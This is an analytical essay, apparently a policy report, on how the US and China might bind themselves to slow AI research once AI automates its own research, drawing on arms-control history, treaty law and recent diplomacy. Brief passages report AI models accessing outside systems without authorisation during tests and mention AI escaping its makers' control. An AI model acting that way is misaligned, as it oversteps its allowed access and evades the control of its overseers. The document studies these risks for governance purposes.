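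The rise in *G* from 6 to 20 represents the milestone. Secret research that once produced a slightly better model could now produce one that does the work of a whole laboratory, so an inspection system that was good enough before the trigger fired may not be afterwards.

*W* falls when governments come to think an open race could end in disaster for everyone, perhaps after a serious accident. A government caught cheating then loses much more. In the last row, a government also expects trouble from its own secret project, because AI built in a hurry could escape its makers' control. Officials who believe this have little reason to cheat, so persuading both governments of the danger may improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

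Choussat and Khoja think that inspectors with full access could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off from a busy airport. If so, the chance of detection at a declared site might exceed 84%. The chance would be lower at a hidden site, and anyone who wanted to cheat could train there instead.

The formula also assumes that detection comes early enough to cancel the gains from cheating. If a government gains enough before it is caught to end up with 5 instead of 1, it does better than the 4 it would get by complying, so even certain detection would not deter it.

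A government that expects its rival to cheat becomes more likely to cheat itself, even if the expectation is wrong. In the second row, suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance that its rival is already cheating successfully, which would make its own compliance worth −6. Complying is then worth only 2 on average, and the required chance of detection rises from 84% to about 95%.

Fear of a race may also deter cheating less than the table suggests. Going back to racing would also hurt the government that caught the cheating, so it might prefer to complain about a small violation and keep complying. A rival that expected this could cheat a little at a time.

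### Ukraine's warheads

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders and not to use force against it (United Nations, *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty*, 1994).

The memorandum also contains a small standby obligation for the four countries to consult one another if a question arises about these commitments. One arose in March 2014, when Russian forces occupied Crimea. The United States invited the others to a meeting in Paris on 5 March, and Russia declined to attend, according to the UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014). Russia's foreign minister was in Paris at the time. Brookings' *Honoring Neither the Letter Nor the Law*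 reports that Russian officials gave the novel excuse that they had not signed the memorandum with the government then in Kyiv.

Brookings describes the Budapest Memorandum as politically but not legally binding. A treaty probably wouldn't have made much difference, because the UN Charter's ban on the use of force is legally binding and it didn't restrain Russia either. The order in which the parties had to act seems more important. Ukraine handed over its warheads within a few years and could not get them back, while Russia had to keep its promise indefinitely. Once the warheads were gone, Ukraine had much less leverage to make Russia keep that promise.

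A country that dismantled its largest data centres in exchange for a future share of its rival's AI wealth would be in a similar position. Drafters could reduce the danger by having both countries act at the same time and choosing steps that either could reverse if the other stopped complying.

### American withdrawals from arms treaties

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, after almost thirty years, so that it could build missile defences the treaty prohibited. In its diplomatic note, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it argued that it had to develop, test and deploy missile defences because weapons of mass destruction were spreading to other states and to groups such as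 terrorists. It did not accuse Russia of a breach.

Russia's response was mild. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could get through missile defences. A country that was behind in AI might have no similar reassurance if the leading country quit an agreement to slow down.

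The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under it (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*). The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden cruise missile, gave notice on 2 February 2019, and left on 2 August (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, 2019). Russia denied responsibility and had itself accused the United States of violations.

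The United States responded slowly to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. A State Department statement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the violation to at least the mid-2000s. The U.S. Department of War has published a graphic of American and allied efforts since 2013 to bring Russia back into compliance, so more than five years passed between the first of those efforts and the American withdrawal. An AI agreement would have to work much faster.

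The penalty was also weak, because the main consequence for Russia was the end of a treaty it may no longer have valued. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) recounts that Russia had complained more than a decade earlier that the treaty did not restrain China. American officials had the same worry, and China refused to join. A slowdown between the United States and China could fail for a similar reason if a third country started to catch up.

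These cases overrepresent broken promises, which attract more attention than kept ones. But they do show that governments can leave or ignore a major security agreement without anyone being able to stop them.

### Leaving an agreement lawfully

The INF Treaty had almost the same withdrawal clause as the ABM Treaty. According to the American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, the ABM clause appears to let each party judge for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal are met, and provides no way to review that judgement. The only firm constraint was the requirement to give six months' notice.

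Under the same clause, a government could escape an AI agreement by giving notice as the milestone approached. Drafters could close this loophole by making notice of withdrawal a trigger too, so that a departing country had to slow down until the notice period ended. Finke proposes a notice period of four months and places it at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements, so it would be fairly short by historical standards.

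Leaving out the withdrawal clause would make lawful exit harder. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without such a clause can normally withdraw only if all the parties consent, they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But a government with no lawful way out may break the agreement, which Finke considers more likely when a treaty leaves states too little freedom.

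Accusing the other side of cheating is a quicker way out. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex, 1969) lets one party to a two-country treaty suspend its duties if the other commits a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In February 2019 the United States suspended its duties under the INF Treaty the same day it gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and no court had to confirm the breach first. A government tired of a slowdown might point to an unexplained jump in its rival's test scores and do the same. The convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so an AI agreement could require the joint panel to find a breach before either side suspended anything.

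A government might also plead a *fundamental change of circumstances*. Article 62 of the convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* says that states may invoke the rule only in exceptional circumstances. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of it to leave a treaty on dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited political upheaval, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge.

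If the treaty's trigger named AI research automation, a government could hardly claim that it had not foreseen it. It might have a better argument if research sped up far more than anyone had expected, or if a country outside the agreement got close to overtaking its members. Finke considers the second scenario one likely way to satisfy Article 62. The drafters could weaken both arguments by saying in the treaty what should happen in each case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so Article 62 would mostly affect how other countries judged a withdrawal.

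### Why a good compliance record can mislead

States obey most of their treaties most of the time. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states do so with little enforcement, and that most violations come from vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected social and economic change. On this view, help and discussion work better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments mostly sign treaties they find easy to obey. They imagine a school official who finds that the local orchestra still makes few mistakes after losing three-quarters of its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. To judge a compliance record, one has to know the treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes states depart from what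 they would have done without it.

Treaties that require larger policy changes need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by breaking them. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a violation leads to two periods of retaliation. A cut of about 37% needs retaliation that never ends, and no threat of retaliation can sustain a larger cut.

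Many famous agreements are shallow by this measure. SALT I (1972) froze each superpower's land-based missile launchers at roughly the number it already had or was building. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When world trade rules became deeper in the 1990s, enforcement also became stronger. A country that lost a dispute could no longer block the ruling, which now stood unless every member rejected it.

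One exception is the INF Treaty, which brought deep cuts without formal enforcement, although Downs and colleagues suspect that the change in the Soviet political system explains much of that success. Another is the Montreal Protocol, where developing countries' later duties came with funding, which is closer to the help that Chayes and Chayes recommended than to punishment.

A dormant AI agreement would ask almost nothing of either government at first, but it could become one of the most demanding kinds of treaty when its trigger fired. Both governments might comply perfectly for three years because compliance required so little. That record would be very weak evidence of whether they would stop their best laboratories if the trigger fired in the fourth year.

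### What might hold governments to a slowdown

An agreement's duties could start small and grow. Powell's result suggests that a bargain can survive a large shift in power if the shift comes in small steps. An agreement might first slightly limit the growth of research computing, then tighten the limit as AI took over more of the research. Each violation would bring only a modest gain, and each side could check that the other had complied before taking the next step. But a patient government could still obey all the small limits and break the large one, and a sudden advance could skip several steps.

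To penalise cheating, the two countries could each deposit funds with a third party and forfeit them if the panel found a breach, or they could link the slowdown to tariff cuts. The penalty would have to be very large to work on its own. In the calculation above, lowering the required chance of detection from 84% to 40% would take a penalty of 22, which is more than the whole gain from cheating. Russia continued its war in Ukraine even after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022. Someone would also have to decide that a breach had occurred, and other countries could easily refuse to recognise that decision, as happened with the snapback of sanctions on Iran.

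Finke expects the main penalty for a great power that breaks an AI agreement to be damage to its reputation. But reputation matters most to a country that still needs trading partners, and Finke is unsure how much a country with advanced AI would gain from trading with countries that lack it. A government that expected to win the AI race outright might not care about its reputation.

The two countries could instead give each other the means to stop the computing. In one arrangement Finke describes, the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would reduce the gain from cheating and could allow a response to a breach within hours instead of years. It also fits Fearon's observation that a rising state may want to limit its new strength if doing so avoids an attack. For example, European powers that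 gained territory in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

Finke does not assume that governments will have such keys, and the keys would not work on chips a country had hidden. Each government would also worry that the other might use its key for blackmail, or that hackers might steal it. Separating the chips used for research from those that run hospitals and banks would limit the harm, but companies routinely move work between chips.

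Domestic law passed in advance would make a breach slower and more public. Congress could require American companies to stop specified research as soon as the panel confirmed the trigger. An administration that wanted to race would then have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. This could be a stronger restraint than the treaty, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. President Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking Congress for a vote. Fearon notes that leaders can make their statements more believable by arranging to suffer politically at home if the statements prove false, and a public law would have some of that effect.

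A later Congress can change a US law requiring compliance, and a president may enforce it half-heartedly or use an emergency exemption. Beijing might doubt the law for those reasons. Washington would have even more reason to doubt a Chinese law, because China's courts and legislature do not act independently of the Communist Party's leaders.

The harshest remedy is a threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb the data centres. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

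One advantage of the threat over a deposit is that it becomes more believable as the stakes rise. A country that expects to fall permanently behind has the strongest reason to attack, as it does in Fearon's and Powell's models. Critics of the paper, including analysts at RAND, have doubted whether the threat would be stable. A government may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, and so attack too late or for no reason. Developers can spread their work across many sites and keep copies of their models, so an attack might only delay them. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers.

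An agreement would help with part of this by giving both sides a shared line and inspectors to report who had crossed it. But if governments enforced the line by sabotage, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a compliant laboratory rather than an unnecessary pause.

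## Can non-binding statements lead to a binding agreement?

Governments have not yet signed a binding agreement on AI research automation. They have issued several political statements about advanced AI, and scientists and companies have issued their own. None of these creates a legal duty, but some strong treaties began with similarly non-binding statements.

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

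In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They did not mention AI that improves itself, and none of them promised to stop or limit anything. The declaration's main value for a later agreement is that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

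Ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closer to a trigger in Seoul the following May. In a statement that China did not sign, they said they intended to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The possible signs of severe risk they listed included a model's ability to evade human oversight or to replicate and adapt without human permission.

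The closing statement of the February 2025 Paris summit contained no thresholds. The French hosts had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to AI. China signed this time, along with about 60 other countries, but the United States and Britain refused. Nobody faced noticeable consequences for missing the deadline, because the ministers had only stated an intention.

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul that, before the Paris summit, they would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and many did. But each company chose its own thresholds and can change them, and governments have still not set a threshold together.

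### Red lines written by scientists

Scientists wrote the joint text that comes closest to naming AI research automation. It came out of a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Its first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement here includes creating a new system with similar or greater abilities.

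Drafters would find this hard to use as a trigger. A laboratory could comply by having an employee approve every training run, as it could with a trigger based on AI's share of research. The wording also mixes a system's abilities, which evaluators can test, with human approval, which they would have to learn about from the company's records. The signatories had no authority over any laboratory and did not oblige even themselves to stop working on such systems.

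In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on verifiable and enforced red lines by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, but gave examples that included systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on any red lines. Some employees of AI companies signed the call, but this did not commit their employers to anything.

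### The September dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have gone further with each other than either has at the global summits. On 20 September, four days before the two presidents met in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent had made the proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

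The two governments published separate accounts of the result on 26 September. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. However, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese account placed it in November. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, which Wu describes as one page long and light on details, also mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

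The White House seems to treat "super intelligence incidents" and "AI-related incidents" as equivalent, so the difference is probably stylistic. In a treaty, however, it could cause a dispute. A government that wanted to report little could argue that "super intelligence incidents" meant only those involving the most advanced systems, whereas "AI-related incidents" might include a crash between two driverless cars.

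Neither government has published an alert threshold. After the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. A week later, Bessent still described the notification process as a proposal, which he assumed Beijing would accept, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). By 10 November he was saying that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The only hints of a threshold, both from the American side, are that an incident should be "serious" and that it could affect national security.

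Nobody outside the two governments could say whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about recent accidents involving AI models. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal test, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

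Even a clear definition of an incident would not make the channel a trigger for research automation. A laboratory could reach the milestone without an accident, and its government would then have nothing to report.

### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate meeting. Yonhap had taken the September wording to refer to the presidents' meeting, so the presidents' conversation on 19 November may have been the promised exchange.

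Trump and Xi's meeting produced little that someone drafting a binding agreement could use. BigGo Finance reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of their "minimum guardrails". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel.

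The statement on military AI rests mainly on an interview that Bessent gave the day after the summit. He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that use AI, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Using a drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding limits AI research.

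Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing still went ahead with the meeting.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after hosting Xi, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

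- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It does not oblige any company to slow down, report to a foreign government or stop at a given level of research automation, and no Chinese company signed it.

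The outside auditors could still supply some of the evidence a joint panel would need, although Beijing would have as little reason to trust them as to trust embedded evaluators. The accord also has no Chinese counterpart.

### How soft commitments harden

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) gives the standard account of such arrangements. It compares agreements by how firmly they oblige the parties, how precise the rules are, and how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply them. *Hard law* is high on all three, and an agreement becomes *soft law* when it weakens on any of them. The incident channel is about as soft as an agreement can be, because neither government has a legal duty to use it, nobody has defined an incident, and no outside body has a role.

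Abbott and Snidal think governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It takes less time to negotiate, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn about a problem before they fix the terms. Abbott and Snidal treat soft law as a possible step towards hard law, but they also think governments may reasonably want it for its own sake.

A non-binding commitment can lead to a binding one because people start to use it. Officials who exchange alerts have to agree on which events warrant one, and treaty lawyers can later copy their definition. Each side learns from regular meetings whom to call and which of the other's statements to take literally. Critics can also quote a public promise, so a government that breaks it may lose some of its reputation even though no court can punish it.

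The US–China channel has done little of this so far. The two governments do not yet use the same name for the technology. Their first official dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking, which one meeting every two years would not create. Concern for reputation also does little to make a government report "incidents", because the term is undefined and nobody can show that a government failed to report one.

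### Ozone: from vague promise to limits in 30 months

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It was legally binding, so it is not a pure example of a non-binding statement that became a treaty, but its commitments were very weak. The parties agreed to do research, exchange data and take "appropriate measures", but they did not limit any chemical. They had failed to agree on limits because each side proposed rules that suited it. The United States and its allies, which had largely given up CFCs in spray cans, wanted others to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its manufacturers were not close to reaching.

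Thirty months later, in September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999. British scientists' announcement of the Antarctic ozone hole, two months after the Vienna conference, helped, although Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence because nobody had yet proved what caused the hole. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986.

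The preparations made in Vienna also mattered. The conference asked the UN Environment Programme to convene further talks on CFCs, aiming for a protocol in 1987. Officials and scientists spent much of 1986 in workshops on the effects and costs of possible rules, and formal negotiations began that December. The ministers in Seoul also set a deadline, but they left the work to France, the host of the next summit, which wanted to talk about other things. The ozone talks had a permanent body whose staff wanted a protocol, and everyone knew which chemicals they were discussing.

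### Autonomous weapons: 13 years to begin drafting

Governments decided in November 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They have met in Geneva most years since, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons.

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

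These talks had most of what is supposed to turn a non-binding commitment into a binding one. The same officials met repeatedly and developed a common vocabulary, and governments put principles on record that critics could quote. The talks still produced no treaty, because leading military powers did not want one and the forum works by consensus, so any of them could block it. Meanwhile, armies kept developing the weapons and had more to lose from a ban each year. AI companies and their governments are in a similar position, but most forecasts expect AI to automate its own research in far less than 13 years.

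### Europe's offer of a bigger cut

The third case is a conditional pledge. In March 2007, EU leaders committed the EU to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". The EU repeated the offer after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference but never declared that the condition had been met.

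Cost only partly explains this. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that a recession had made cuts cheaper, and that a 30% cut would cost about €81 billion a year by 2020, only €11 billion more than the EU had expected to pay for a 20% cut when it adopted the measures. Still, Poland and other members that relied on coal resisted a tougher target. The EU's emissions in 2020 were about 31% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, so it made roughly the cut it had offered without ever accepting an obligation to make it.

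The EU's promise was flawed because the EU wrote the condition, judged whether others had met it, and would have had to act if it decided they had. The word "comparable" was vague enough to let it say no indefinitely. A Chinese promise to slow down if the United States made "comparable" efforts, or a similar American promise to China, would have the same flaw. A condition based on a test score would leave less room for argument, provided that the government making the promise did not also control the test.

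### The case that statements replace treaties

Some scholars doubt that soft law, meaning non-binding commitments, leads to binding agreements in a dispute like this one. In *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree about who should gain, they may use soft law to weaken or displace hard law. Signing a non-binding statement can also ease the pressure on a government to act.

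American officials have given this view some support. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen, on the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Amodei called the White House accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks's view is closer to the administration's policy.

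Such remarks do not rule out a binding agreement. Reagan's interior secretary was still opposing strict ozone controls a few months before the United States signed the Montreal Protocol. A statement can replace a treaty only if a treaty was otherwise likely, and no binding US–China limit on AI research was on offer in September. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If she is right, the incident channel did very little to reduce the chance of a treaty. The accord is more likely to take the place of binding rules, because Congress could regulate American companies without Beijing's agreement.

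The argument that non-binding statements substitute for a binding agreement will become stronger if the dialogue continues without producing definitions, because a government that wanted a binding agreement would by now want to write some down.

### What the incident channel would need

The United States and the Soviet Union began with a communication channel and later accepted duties to notify each other. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline, which neither had to use. Eight years later, in 1971, they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1988, 25 years after the hotline agreement, they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile.

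The US–China channel is at the 1963 stage at best. The table compares it with the parts of a triggered agreement.

| Part | The channel so far | What the governments would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Accidents involving AI | AI research automation, whether or not anything goes wrong |
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents, undefined | A written test with a fixed threshold |
| Detection | Each government's own word | Joint testing of unreleased models |
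| Decision rule | The sender decides | A panel, with a rule for tied votes |
| Standby obligation | None known after an alert | A limit on research that starts on a set day |
| Release condition | None | A test or timetable for ending the limit |

The first additions would require little of either government. The two could list a few kinds of reportable event, including a model passing an agreed test of research ability. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and such a list would fit that description.

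Governments could then require regular reports even when nothing had happened. At present, if Washington reports nothing, Beijing cannot tell whether no incident has occurred or the Americans have decided not to mention one. Under a reporting rule, each government would confirm every month that no laboratory in its country had passed the test. A government that wanted to hide a breakthrough would have to make a false statement. A whistleblower or a leaked document could expose it and damage the government's reputation, even without inspectors.

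These reports could begin as a political statement. The two governments could also make them binding fairly quickly, since the 1971 agreement took effect the day it was signed, without a Senate vote. Joint testing and a panel would take longer to negotiate.

The largest step is from sharing information to accepting a limit. The Cold War notification agreements were binding, but they did not reduce anyone's arsenal. The limits came from separate negotiations, in which each side had to give up weapons it wanted. The United States and China could likewise build a reliable, legally binding alert system and still have no duty to slow down when an alert arrived. To create that duty, they would have to agree beforehand on what each must do after an alert, which would reopen the argument over whose lead the agreement preserves.

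Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Xinhua, they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. The plan could include a written definition of a reportable AI incident.
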